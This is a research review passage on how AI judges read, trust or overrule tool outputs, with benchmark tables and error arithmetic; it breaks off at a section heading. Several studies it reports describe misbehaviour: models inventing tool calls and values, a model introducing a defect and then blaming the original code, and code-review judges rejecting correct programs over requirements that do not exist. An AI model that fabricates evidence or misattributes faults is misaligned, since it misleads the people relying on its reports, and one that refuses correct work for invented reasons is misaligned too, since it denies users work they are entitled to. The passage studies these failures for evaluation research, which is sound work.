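Kate and colleagues' main experiment compares two ways of getting an answer out of a tool output. The model either reads the JSON and answers, or writes a Python function that extracts the answer. The researchers collected real outputs from six online services, covering hotels, car rentals, aircraft seats, shoes and company filings. For each service the outputs averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters. They wrote 50 question templates and used their own code to find the correct answers, which gave 1,298 questions of three types:

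- 580 ask for a single value, such as the size of a room.
- 394 ask for all entries that meet a condition, such as hotels with free parking.
- 324 require combining several entries, for instance by counting them.

The study covered 15 models from 2024 and 2025. An answer counted as correct if it matched the reference, apart from differences such as capitalization, list order or rounding. The table gives results for four of the models. In every case, the model also received a schema, which describes the data's fields and their types.

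| Model | Method | Single value | Filtering | Combining | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Direct | 95.7% | 44.7% | 56.5% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Program | 78.8% | 64.2% | 78.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 90.5% | 41.9% | 45.1% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | Program | 79.7% | 60.7% | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Direct | 93.6% | 39.8% | 50.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Program | 76.7% | 74.6% | 84.9% | 78.1% |
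| gpt-oss-120b | Direct | 31.6% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 28.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Program | 86.4% | 67.5% | 96.6% | 83.2% |

The 83.2% in the last row was the best overall score in this comparison. Programs had a large advantage on questions that involved filtering or combining entries, but most models were better at looking up a single value by reading. When GPT-4o switched from reading to programs, 40% of its answers to combining questions went from wrong to right and 2% went from right to wrong. On single-value questions, 1% went from wrong to right and 14% from right to wrong.

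The zero for gpt-oss-120b is unlikely to mean that it could never read a list, because the scoring marks an answer wrong if the model adds an explanation, which some models did constantly. One distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,044 characters on questions whose correct answers averaged six. Low scores for direct answers therefore reflect both misreading and failure to follow the format. More lenient scoring narrowed the gap between the methods, but accuracy stayed well below 90%.

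A model that writes a program to process tool output still has to pick the right field and handle the data's format, such as prices stored as text beginning with "USD" instead of as plain numbers. A mistake here occurs in the program instead of in the model's reading of the output, and it can be hard to see. Almost all the programs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 ran without errors, so their wrong answers usually came from programs that ran but extracted the wrong data.

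Kate and colleagues also examined 50 failures by hand. Besides formatting errors and programs that crashed, they found confusion about how fields were nested and about fields with similar meanings. To test whether irrelevant data contributed to the errors, they removed everything that the correct solution didn't use, which cut the average output from 60,968 characters to 5,056. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. This is good evidence that irrelevant data around the answer causes many of the errors, though the method isn't practical because it requires already knowing the solution.

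These models answered questions about data, which resembles a judge's task of reading tool output but leaves out the verdict. The results also matter more for judges that inspect databases and files than for one like TIR-Judge, whose programs may print only a line or two. The models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform.

Developers have adopted the approach anyway. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026) includes a component that has the model write a short parsing function, so that only the extracted answer enters its context. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) covers models released up to July 2026, but it tests how they make calls. On tasks that required at least 12 calls in a row, models scored up to 18.8 percentage points higher when they wrote the calls as a program than when they made each call separately and received every result in between.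 The paper attributes the difference to the extra model turn that each separate call requires. The model could misread a result during such a turn, but the experiment doesn't isolate that error.

### Judging long recordings

Lù and colleagues tested judges on recordings of people using a computer, each a series of screenshots with a log of clicks and typing. The judge had to decide whether the person had carried out an instruction. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in a requirement that mattered for success, and recorded themselves carrying out both. A recording with its own instruction is a positive case, and swapping the instructions within a pair gives negative cases, in which someone competently completes a slightly different task. After review, the benchmark had 523 positive and 850 negative cases, with a median length of 121 steps.

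Some judges received the entire recording in one request. Others had the files on disk and could use tools to search the log and open any screenshot any number of times. The table covers the 528 harder cases. To select them, the researchers had three other models judge every case eight times each and kept the cases with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24.

| Judge | Access to the recording | Correct on positive cases | Correct on negative cases | Average of the two |
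|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One request | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One request | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | One request | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tools | 61.7% | 31.9% | 46.8% |
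| Gemma 4 31B | One request | 63.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% |

Accuracy on positive cases is the true acceptance rate. The false acceptance rate is roughly 100% minus accuracy on negative cases, but not exactly, because a missing or malformed verdict also counts as an error. A judge that always gave the same verdict would average 50% across the two kinds of case.

Tools helped GPT-5.5 on both kinds of case and made almost no difference to Gemini's average. With tools, Qwen rejected a few more of the negative cases but also many more recordings that were fine. Gemma did worse than a judge that always gave the same verdict.

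Part of the explanation may be that the judges opened so few images. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 images per recording, Claude Opus 4.7 opened eight and Qwen opened six. Gemma opened one, the minimum in the instructions. But opening more images isn't enough, since Gemini opened 30 and still finished behind GPT-5.5. A judge also has to guess which moments matter and notice when what they show conflicts with the instruction. The end of the recording is a poor place to look, since a judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot averaged 49.1% in a separate test.

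In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which the user posted a project update to a channel for the entire staff, which the instruction hadn't asked for. GPT-5.5 rejected it. All the requested work was done, so a judge that checked only for that would find nothing wrong. In another case, Claude rejected a successful recording. Its stated reason was that a copy of some code was in the program's default folder instead of the one named in the instruction. Lù and colleagues present this as Claude giving too much weight to a deviation, but Claude may also have misread the path.

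The comparison can't show whether tools themselves help or hurt, because the judges with tools also saw screenshots in a different form and ran inside different software, which managed their context differently. With the same prompt and cases, Qwen averaged 71.6% in one such program and 51.2% in another, so the software matters a great deal. The cases were also designed to be near misses, and less subtle failures would presumably be easier to catch. Even on the 683 easier cases, GPT-5.5 with tools averaged 92.6%, less than the 96.0% Qwen reached without them.

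### Running a simulation and drawing the wrong conclusion

A judge can also produce its own evidence by running the program it is judging. Berman and colleagues collected 32 short Python programs that simulate heat, waves or fluid flow, and made a faulty version of each, for example by flipping a sign. The faulty programs still run but get the physics wrong. Varying the comments and variable names brought the total to 256 programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, each at two reasoning settings, first judged every program by reading it. They could then take up to six actions, such as running a modified version or analyzing saved results, before giving a final verdict.

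Running the code helped overall. Gemini 2.5 without reasoning gained 9.3 percentage points in accuracy, and Gemini 3.7 at its high setting, which was already right 93% of the time, gained 1.9. But some errors remained. In one wave simulation, Gemini 3.7 overlooked a spurious force that violated conservation laws. It ran the program, found that the saved values matched the values it expected, and declared the simulation valid. The values accurately recorded what the program did, but the model wrongly took them as confirming the physics, when its test only examined behavior that the faulty program had produced.

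A model can also reach the right verdict while misreading the evidence. Gemini 2.5 correctly called a fluid simulation invalid after seeing it break down into NaN ("not a number") values, but it blamed the formula for the speed of a shock wave, which was fine, and missed a flipped sign elsewhere. When Gemini 2.5 correctly rejected faulty programs at its higher reasoning setting, 31% of its explanations identified none of the real defects. Gemini 3.7 named at least one every time. Another language model graded these explanations, and it agreed with a human expert on 18 of 20 about whether they named none, some or all of the defects.

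Gemini 2.5 without reasoning did worse when programs had misleading comments. When the comments came from a program for a different kind of equation, it accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after running them. Running the code also didn't help it tell valid programs from faulty ones. It scored the faulty version of a program higher than the valid one in 12% of pairs before running the code and 13% afterwards. With reasoning turned on, running the code reduced this rate from 15% to 6%.

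In preliminary trials, Berman and colleagues also saw a model rewrite a program, introduce a defect, and then report that defect as a fault in the original. The tool output was correct for the code that ran, but the model attributed it to the wrong program. The researchers responded by showing the model the original code again before it gave its final verdict.

In a further experiment, Berman and colleagues found that models don't treat all evidence alike. They gave eight open-weight models four accounts of the same physical system: code, equations, a verbal description and the numerical results of a simulation. In some cases they corrupted one account and asked the model to identify it. When the code was corrupted, the models blamed the numerical results 21% of the time, although those results came from the original, correct code. They blamed each of the other sound accounts between 1% and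 9% of the time.

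## Correct results overruled and wrong results accepted

A judge that reads a tool output correctly may still have to choose between that output and its own answer. Suppose a judge skims a poem, estimates that it has 392 words, and then gets a count of 321 from the interpreter. Overruling the count would usually be a mistake, but it would be right if the judge noticed that its program contained only part of the poem. Deference, which means adopting a tool output over one's own answer, can also be right or wrong. Most research on this choice studies models that solve problems, so its results apply to judges only by analogy.

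### The four cases

What a good judge should do depends on whether its own answer and the tool output are right.

| | Tool output right | Tool output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Own answer right** | Give the answer on which both agree | Overrule the tool |
| **Own answer wrong** | Defer to the tool | Reject both, report the disagreement, and check again or abstain |

A model that always accepts the tool's answer succeeds when the tool is right (the left column), and a model that never accepts it succeeds when its own answer is right (the top row). Neither policy works when both answers are wrong. The judge can't look up which case it is in, but it can check whether the two answers agree, and it may have some clues, such as whether its program contains the whole poem.

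*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin et al., 2026) uses these four cases to test how models handle conflicts between a tool and their own memory. Two annotators also judged what an assistant should do in 100 conflicts, without being told which source was right. They generally preferred a response that reported the disagreement to one that silently picked a side.

Sometimes a model's own answer and the answer from its tools are wrong in the same way, so there is no disagreement to report. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2025) shows that wrong answers can also match on other kinds of questions. Seven models answered questions in mathematics, science and other subjects twice, once from memory alone and once using only tools. The table gives results for four of the models, as shares of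 all questions.

| Model | Both right | Only tool-based answer right | Only memory right | Both wrong, same answer | Both wrong, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 12.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.3% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.1% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 3.4% | 36.4% |

When both of GPT-4o's answers were wrong, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. A judge that checked for errors only when it disagreed with its tool would miss those cases.

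The table also shows that using a tool can make a model's answers worse. QwQ answered a third of the questions correctly from memory but incorrectly with tools. A tool-based answer depends on which tool the model chooses, how it calls the tool and how it interprets the output, so this result is only weak evidence about the tools themselves.

The paper gives 49.8% as the average rate of conflict, but the seven rates in its table average 39.9%. By the paper's formal definitions, when GPT-4o had to settle a conflict itself, it chose wrongly in 41.9% of cases where only the tool was right and 41.7% of cases where only memory was right, which is little better than chance. But the paper's discussion treats these percentages as shares of all responses, so it isn't clear what they measure.

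### Correct results that models overrule

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give a clear example of a model overruling a correct calculation. The task was to find the smallest squared distance between the origin and the curve $y = x^2/2 - 9$. The squared distance to a point on the curve is $x^2 + y^2$. Writing $u$ for $x^2$ gives

$$D^2 = u + \left(\frac{u}{2} - 9\right)^2 = \frac{u^2}{4} - 8u + 81 = \frac{(u-16)^2}{4} + 17$$

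The squared term can't be negative, so the minimum is 17, at $u = 16$. The model first calculated 18 without code. It then wrote a Python program to check, and the program printed 17.0000000000000. The model redid its calculation, got 18 again and gave that as its final answer.

The judge could have ruled out 18 as the minimum squared distance without trusting either calculation. The point (4, −1) lies on the curve, and its squared distance from the origin is 16 + 1 = 17.

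In another of their examples, all but one of the interior angles of a convex polygon add up to 1070°, and the model had to find the number of sides. The program correctly returned 8, because the angles of an eight-sided polygon add up to 1080°, leaving 10° for the missing angle. The model treated this result as an error, reworked the problem and noted that 10° was a valid angle. It then answered 12, which would require an impossible missing angle of 730°.

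Xu, Ji and colleagues had a language model audit more than 32,000 solutions to find out how common such cases are. They focused on four models with about 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to use Python on mathematics problems. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the model's reasoning and the program's output, and in more than half of those conflicts the model went with its own reasoning. On each of four sets of problems, at least 15% of every model's wrong answers came after its program had returned a correct result.

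The 15% figure probably mixes misreading with overruling. For this count, Xu, Ji and colleagues instructed the auditor to check whether the program's result was correct, not whether the model rejected it. A model that misread a correct result, or used it properly and then made a mistake in a later step, could therefore get the same label as one that insisted on 18. The researchers also don't report comparing the auditor's labels with human ones.

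The 15% figure is also a share of errors, not of all problems. One of the models, ToRL-7B, solved 82.2% of the MATH-500 problems, so 15% of its errors would be only 2.7% of the problems.

SimpleTIR-7B's prompt may have encouraged it to overrule the interpreter. The prompt describes the program's output as merely auxiliary and adds, "you can choose to believe or not believe it". The other three models' prompts contain nothing similar, but those models also passed the 15% mark.

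### A threshold on the model's confidence

Xu, Ji and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no further training. When the model has written a program, their software measures how confident the model was as it wrote. For each of the program's $n$ tokens, it takes the probability that the model gave to the most likely token at that point. It then combines these probabilities into a geometric mean:

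$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \max p(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

If $C$ is at least 0.96, the software inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning to the effect that the model is confident in the code and should believe the result. If $C$ is lower, the software instead inserts an instruction to consider improving the code or changing the reasoning. On the distance problem, $C$ was 0.974, and the model accepted 17.

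The method raised the average accuracy of eight models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across five sets of mathematics problems. ReTool-32B gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 69.2%. For some models, most of the benefit came from one set. The four 7-billion-parameter models gained 10.3 to 16.6 points on Minerva Math but only 1.1 to 3.0 on MATH-500.

Varying the threshold gave the best evidence that neither blanket policy works. Accuracy fell both when the threshold was so low that the model was always told to trust the tool and when it was so high that the model was always told to reconsider. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well.

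The measure can miss errors because a model can be confident while writing the wrong program. It could write `int(0.29*100)` with high confidence and then be told to believe the incorrect result, 28. Xu, Ji and colleagues show that, for two models, confidence in the code tends to rise with another model's rating of the preceding reasoning. This makes $C$ a useful sign of whether the model understood the problem, but it doesn't establish that the program tests the right thing. How confident a judge should be before overruling a tool also depends on how often each is wrong.

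### Ignored results in lookup tasks

In mathematics, a model can compare the tool output with its own derivation, but when it looks up a fact, it may have only its memory for comparison. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 questions that required a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools were simulated, and each returned a value chosen to contradict what a model would probably remember. Another 250 questions needed no tool.

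A rule-based program and two language models labeled each response, and the majority label was final. A response counted as ignoring the result if the model called the tool but didn't use its output. The last column below shows the share of responses that ignored the result divided by the share of questions on which the model called the tool.

| Model | Made no valid call | Ignored the result, share of all tool questions | Ignored the result, share of questions with a call |
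|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.87% | 0.67% | 0.8% |
| Grok-4.3 | 11.80% | 1.74% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.64% | 4.41% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.17% | 5.48% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.23% | 11.17% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.64% | 30.43% | 38.3% |

Apart from the two Llama models, no model ignored more than 5.48% of tool results by the benchmark's own measure. Models much more often failed to call the tool at all. The smaller Llama model ignored the most results, yet it called a tool on 98% of the questions that didn't need one. Frequent tool calls are therefore a poor sign that a model will use the results.

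Models also ignored tool results more often in some subjects than in others. By the rule-based labels alone, the median rate among the other 17 models was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models' strong associations with stock prices and similar figures compete with the tool output. But the rule-based program marks a result as ignored if the expected value is missing from the answer, so it can also mislabel a faithful paraphrase.

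The values the tool returns are invented, but the benchmark scores them as correct, so a model that remembered the true value and rejected the simulated one would count as a failure. The rates therefore measure how often models use tool output but don't measure whether models can recognize when to reject it.

### Wrong results that models accept

Varlamov and colleagues controlled whether the tool was right, which let them separate useful from harmful deference. They chose 542 factual questions with short, verifiable answers. Each model first answered without a tool and had to give its best guess. It then received the same question with a completed tool call and its output. In one condition, the output was correct. In another, it was wrong but plausible, such as a different person of the same kind or another date. In the remaining conditions, the tool returned an error message or nothing.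 With three wordings of the instructions, this made 6,504 test cases.

The main results cover four instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained to follow users' instructions, with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

- When a model's own answer was right and the tool was wrong, it kept its answer in 6.5% to 17.1% of cases.
- When its own answer was wrong and the tool was right, it followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases.
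- When both were wrong, it repeated the tool's answer in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases.

These models followed the tool most of the time, whether or not it was right. Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had adopted a wrong tool output, including some from a fifth model without instruction tuning, and found none that mentioned a disagreement. The models had given their own answers in an earlier, separate run, so they may never have formed an answer that could disagree with the tool's in the second run, which would help explain why they mentioned no disagreement.

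Deferring heavily to a tool can also be sensible for a model that knows little. On one version of the test, Llama-3.1-8B's own answer was right for 162 questions and wrong for 378. Each question appeared once with a correct tool output and once with a wrong one, which gives 540 conflicts in which exactly one of Llama and the tool was right. A model that always followed the tool would be right in 378 of them, or 70%. Applying Llama's overall rates to the same numbers also gives about 70%. Its occasional resistance to the tool therefore didn't improve its overall accuracy, because it resisted correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

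A better policy needs a signal that separates right outputs from wrong ones, and early evidence suggests one may exist. In two of four model families, Varlamov and colleagues found that the correct answer ranked near the top in the model's internal representations even when the model gave the tool's wrong answer.

The models are small by current standards, and the study includes no proprietary model. A single test of Llama-3.3-70B suggests that size helps only a little. The model kept its correct answer in 21% of cases where the tool was wrong, and followed the tool in 96% of cases where it was right. But it declined to answer after an error message in only 44% of cases, compared with 74% to 99% for the smaller models.

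### The cost of training models to distrust tools

Varlamov and colleagues then tried to train the four models to choose better through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses. The training examples included equal numbers of right and wrong tool outputs, and the good response was always the correct answer. The researchers divided the questions into two groups and tested each model only on questions it hadn't seen in training.

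| Model | Fine-tuned? | Keeps right answer against wrong tool | Follows right tool | Repeats wrong tool output when both are wrong | Abstains after error message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 31.6% | 92.8% | 78.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | 26.9% | 91.8% | 83.6% | 97.9% |
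| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 3.3% | 97.7% | 92.0% | 77.7% |
| Mistral-7B | No | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 73.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Yes | 53.4% | 57.9% | 37.6% | 16.2% |

Fine-tuning mostly taught Mistral to rely less on tools of any kind. Its rate of keeping right answers rose from 10.9% to 53.4%, but its rate of following a correct tool fell from 86.0% to 57.9%. It looks like the greatest success only if one reads the third column alone. If the tool were right in nine out of ten conflicts in which one side is right, the original Mistral would choose correctly about 78% of the time and the fine-tuned one about 57%. The training improves Mistral's choices only if the tool is right in fewer than about 60% of such conflicts.

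Llama and Gemma became more selective, keeping more of their right answers with no detectable loss in following correct tools. Qwen became more deferential instead. Direct preference optimization, a second method that trains a model to prefer a good response over a bad one, had smaller effects but succeeded and failed on the same models. The same training data can therefore change different models' behavior in different directions, and a developer can't tell whether the training has worked by measuring only resistance to wrong outputs.

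Prompt changes involved similar trade-offs. Warning Llama that the tool might be unreliable raised its rate of keeping right answers by 13 points, but it reduced how often the model followed correct tool output by 7 points and how often it abstained after errors by 61 points. An instruction that allowed the model to abstain and flag the conflict cut its rate of following correct output from 88% to 24%. A judge with that prompt would be very cautious, but it would not follow most of the correct results it received.

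### Why models overrule in one study and defer in another

The two main studies seem to contradict each other. The mathematics models overrule their tools, while the models in *MemToC* give up right answers for wrong tool outputs. Part of the contradiction may arise because Xu, Ji and colleagues report most of their figures for wrong answers. Those figures leave out most cases where a model defers to a correct tool, since the model usually gets the answer right.

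A model can defer strongly to a tool even if 15% of its errors come from overruling correct results. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 problems, the model's own answer is wrong and the tool's is right on 300. If the model follows the tool on 270 of these, overrules it on 30, and makes 170 other errors, the 30 cases are 15% of its 200 errors, even though it followed the tool in 90% of the 300 cases.

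The difference in behavior may still be real, and one possible reason is the type of task. A model that has derived an answer step by step has reasoning to support it, while a model that recalls a name often has only the name. Soni's low rates of ignored results fit this explanation, but no experiment here gives the same models both kinds of task and controls whether the tool is right.

It may also matter whether the model answers before it sees the tool output. On the distance problem, the model had already written down 18 when the program returned 17, so it could recheck its own work and repeat its mistake. The models in *MemToC* received the tool output along with the question. In Zhou's experiment, mathematics judges were far less likely to accept a wrong answer if they had first committed to their own, which suggests that order can have a large effect. But neither tool study varies the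 order while keeping the task the same.

Training is a more promising explanation than model family or size. Several of the mathematics models, including ToRL-7B, start from Qwen2.5-7B, and the instruction-tuned version of that model was the most deferential in *MemToC*. The mathematics models, however, went through reinforcement learning on long solutions with code. The fine-tuning results confirm that training can change how much a model relies on tools, but they don't cover this kind of training.

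Varlamov and colleagues tested the effect of presentation by giving models the same wrong value either as tool output or in a passage of retrieved text. The wrong value misled Qwen 35 points less often when it was in a passage, and Llama 11 points less often, with no clear change for the other three models. Qwen also followed correct values 25 points less often when they were in a passage, so much of its drop came from a general tendency to follow passages less, whether or not they were correct.

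Even irrelevant wording affected how the models used tool output. Deleting the statement that Llama couldn't call the tool again barely changed how often it resisted wrong outputs, but reduced its rate of following correct ones by 9.3 points. The models' ranking also changed with the wording of the instructions. A developer measuring how far a judge relies on its tool should therefore use the judge's actual prompt and output format.

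### Evidence from judges

The most direct test is to give a judge a tool output known to be right or wrong and record whether the verdict follows that output. Li and colleagues altered tool outputs in this way for Themis, but the larger studies of judges test related choices instead.

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that receive a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must decide whether the candidate matches the reference. They replaced some references with wrong answers and told the judges to grade by the reference they were given. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, which were often absurd, and others were wrong but plausible. The table shows accuracy on science questions, where most judges had the most trouble.

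| Judge | Original reference | After random swap | Original reference | After plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

The two columns of original scores differ because the swaps used different sets of questions. Half of the candidates matched the reference, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. The largest losses came from rejecting candidates that matched a swapped reference. The loss almost disappeared when the new reference was the answer the judge would have given without one. This is good evidence that the conflict with the judge's own answer caused the errors, since the judge could follow the same instructions when there was no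 conflict.

These judges overruled supplied information on factual questions, so judges don't always defer on factual tasks. The results may differ from those in *MemToC* partly because its main wrong outputs were plausible. A reference answer also differs from a tool output, because the instructions make it the standard of correctness even if it is false. A judge that rejected a false reference therefore failed its task, despite being factually right. GPT-5's losses were small, so the problem isn't universal, and reasoning helped Qwen a great deal.

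A judge may also lean toward one verdict before it sees any tool output. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether Python programs met their written requirements. Each of more than 700 tasks came with a correct program and a faulty one, and the judges couldn't run either. The table gives the false rejection rate, the share of correct programs that a judge rejected, on a collection called MBPP.

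| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

False acceptance rates on the same collection never exceeded 11.1%, so the judges erred mostly by rejecting. Asking them for more explanation often increased false rejections. In nearly half of their explanations for false rejections, the judges claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that the task didn't contain.

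Jin and Chen reduced the problem by letting test results change the verdict. When a judge rejected a program and proposed a fix, their software ran both versions. It accepted the program if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same or broke something. In a new run of the judges on MBPP, this cut GPT-4o's false rejection rate from 88.7% to 40.0%, while its false acceptance rate rose from zero to 0.4%.

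The procedure relied partly on the collection's own tests, which probably suit its correct programs unusually well. A judge reviewing new code would rarely have tests that good. The experiment also doesn't show whether the judges would have changed their verdicts after seeing a pass, because the software controlled that step.

Berman and colleagues let models revise their verdicts after running the physics simulations. Gemini 3.7 Flash never changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning sometimes withdrew a correct judgment that a program was faulty when the program had misleading comments. Because the simulation outputs were accurate, the experiment tests how models use sound evidence but not whether they can reject a wrong tool output.

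A judge can even accept a tool result that doesn't exist. Two models that Soni left out of the main comparison never made a valid tool call, but sometimes wrote their answers as if they had, naming a tool and giving plausible values. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a second judge reviewed positive scores that had triggered certain automatic rules and found 143 that the record of the system's actions didn't support, including some that gave credit for text that only resembled a tool call. The count comes from another model's judgment and covers only the flagged scores, so it isn't an error rate. A program could catch many of these cases without a learned judge by checking the log for a call that actually ran.

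## How tool errors and judge errors combine

A tool that rarely errs and a judge that rarely misreads its output can still accept many bad answers. In the simplest case, the judge relies only on the tool output, and multiplying a few rates gives the number of bad answers accepted. The result changes if the judge also uses the answer itself, or if the judge and the tool tend to err on the same answers.

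### Acceptance rates after two steps

An answer is good if it meets the requirement and bad if it doesn't. The tool passes good answers at rate $a$ and bad ones at rate $b$. Both rates include errors in how the judge calls the tool, so if the judge writes a program that counts only part of a poem, $a$ is lower even though the interpreter runs the program correctly. The judge accepts an answer at rate $u$ after a pass and at rate $v$ after a fail. It may accept an answer after a fail because it misread the tool's result or because it overruled it, and the arithmetic is the same in both cases.

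Suppose that the judge depends on the answer only through the tool output, so that $u$ and $v$ don't differ between good and bad answers. The judge then accepts a good answer after either a correct pass or a wrong fail, and a bad answer after either a wrong pass or a correct fail:

$$\text{true acceptance rate} = au + (1-a)v$$

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = bu + (1-b)v$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the difference $D$:

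$$D = (a-b)(u-v)$$

Statisticians call the difference between the two acceptance rates Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often. In the formula, the combined index is the tool's index, $a-b$, times the judge's, $u-v$. Since $u-v$ is at most 1, reading the output can't raise the index above the tool's own, in keeping with the data-processing inequality. A fixed scoring rule that accepts every pass and rejects every fail has $u=1$ and $v=0$, so it leaves the tool's rates unchanged. If the tool is exact and the call is right, $a=1$ and $b=0$. The two acceptance rates are then $u$ and $v$, so all the error comes from the judge's reading of the output.

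In a hypothetical example, $a=0.98$, $b=0.01$, $u=0.95$ and $v=0.08$. The true acceptance rate is $0.931+0.0016$, or 93.3%. The false acceptance rate is $0.0095+0.0792$, or 8.9%, compared with 1% for the tool alone. The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, of which 20% are good.

| | Good answers accepted, of 200 | Bad answers accepted, of 800 | Share of accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
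| Tool's verdict alone | 196 | 8 | 96% |
| Judge reading the tool | 187 | 71 | 72% |

In about 63 of the judge's 71 false acceptances, the tool correctly failed the answer and the judge misread the result. Replacing the tool with one that makes no errors would still leave 64 false acceptances, whereas lowering $v$, the rate at which the judge misreads a fail, from 8% to 2% would leave 23. Bad answers are common here and the tool fails nearly all of them, so even a low misreading rate causes more false acceptances than any other error.

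Errors also build up when a requirement needs several checks. If a judge reads each of ten outputs correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all ten correctly 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}$). If its errors are dependent, this figure could be as high as 98%, if all the misreadings fall on the same answers, or as low as 80%, if no two ever do. When a judge accepts an answer only if every check seems to pass, these errors mostly cause false rejections. With independent errors, the judge rejects 18% of good answers. It accepts an answer that fails exactly one check only 1.7% of the time, because it has to misread that check and read the other nine correctly.

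### When a judge should overrule a fail

The judge in the example overrules the tool at random. It receives 796 fail verdicts, 4 on good answers and 792 on bad ones, and accepts 8% of the answers in each group. On average, that means accepting about 0.3 good answers and 63 bad ones. A judge that also looks at the answer can do better because it can sometimes detect that the tool's verdict is wrong.

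Bayes' rule gives the point at which overruling pays. Let $w$ be the judge's own odds that the answer is good, meaning the probability that it is good divided by the probability that it is bad, based on everything except the tool output. If the judge's evidence is independent of the tool's errors, a fail multiplies these odds by the rate at which good answers fail divided by the rate at which bad answers fail:

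$$w \times \frac{1-a}{1-b} = w \times \frac{0.02}{0.99} = \frac{w}{49.5}$$

Accepting is the better bet only if the combined odds are above 1, so after a fail the judge's own odds must exceed 49.5 to 1, a probability of about 98%. A pass multiplies the judge's odds by $a/b$, which is 98, so the judge should then reject only if its own odds are below 1 to 98. If a false acceptance does five times as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold for accepting after a fail rises to about 248 to 1.

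The threshold depends on how the judge calls the tool as well as on the tool itself. If 5% of the judge's programs are broken and fail every answer, $a$ drops to 0.931, $b$ to 0.0095, and the threshold to about 14 to 1. If the judge can tell that a program was broken, its output is no evidence either way, and the judge should rely on its own odds or, better, run a corrected program.

A judge that sees the answer may accept a fraction $v_g$ of the good answers that the tool failed and a fraction $v_b$ of the bad ones. This raises the true acceptance rate by $(1-a)v_g$ and the false acceptance rate by $(1-b)v_b$. Overruling the tool helps on average only if it widens the gap between these rates, which requires $v_g$ to be more than 49.5 times $v_b$, the same number as before. A judge that rescued 60% of the good answers that the tool failed would have to accept fewer than 1.2% of the bad ones.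 This is possible when the tool's errors are easy to recognize, but a judge relying on a general impression that an answer looks right will rarely be that selective.

### Errors that cancel and errors that coincide

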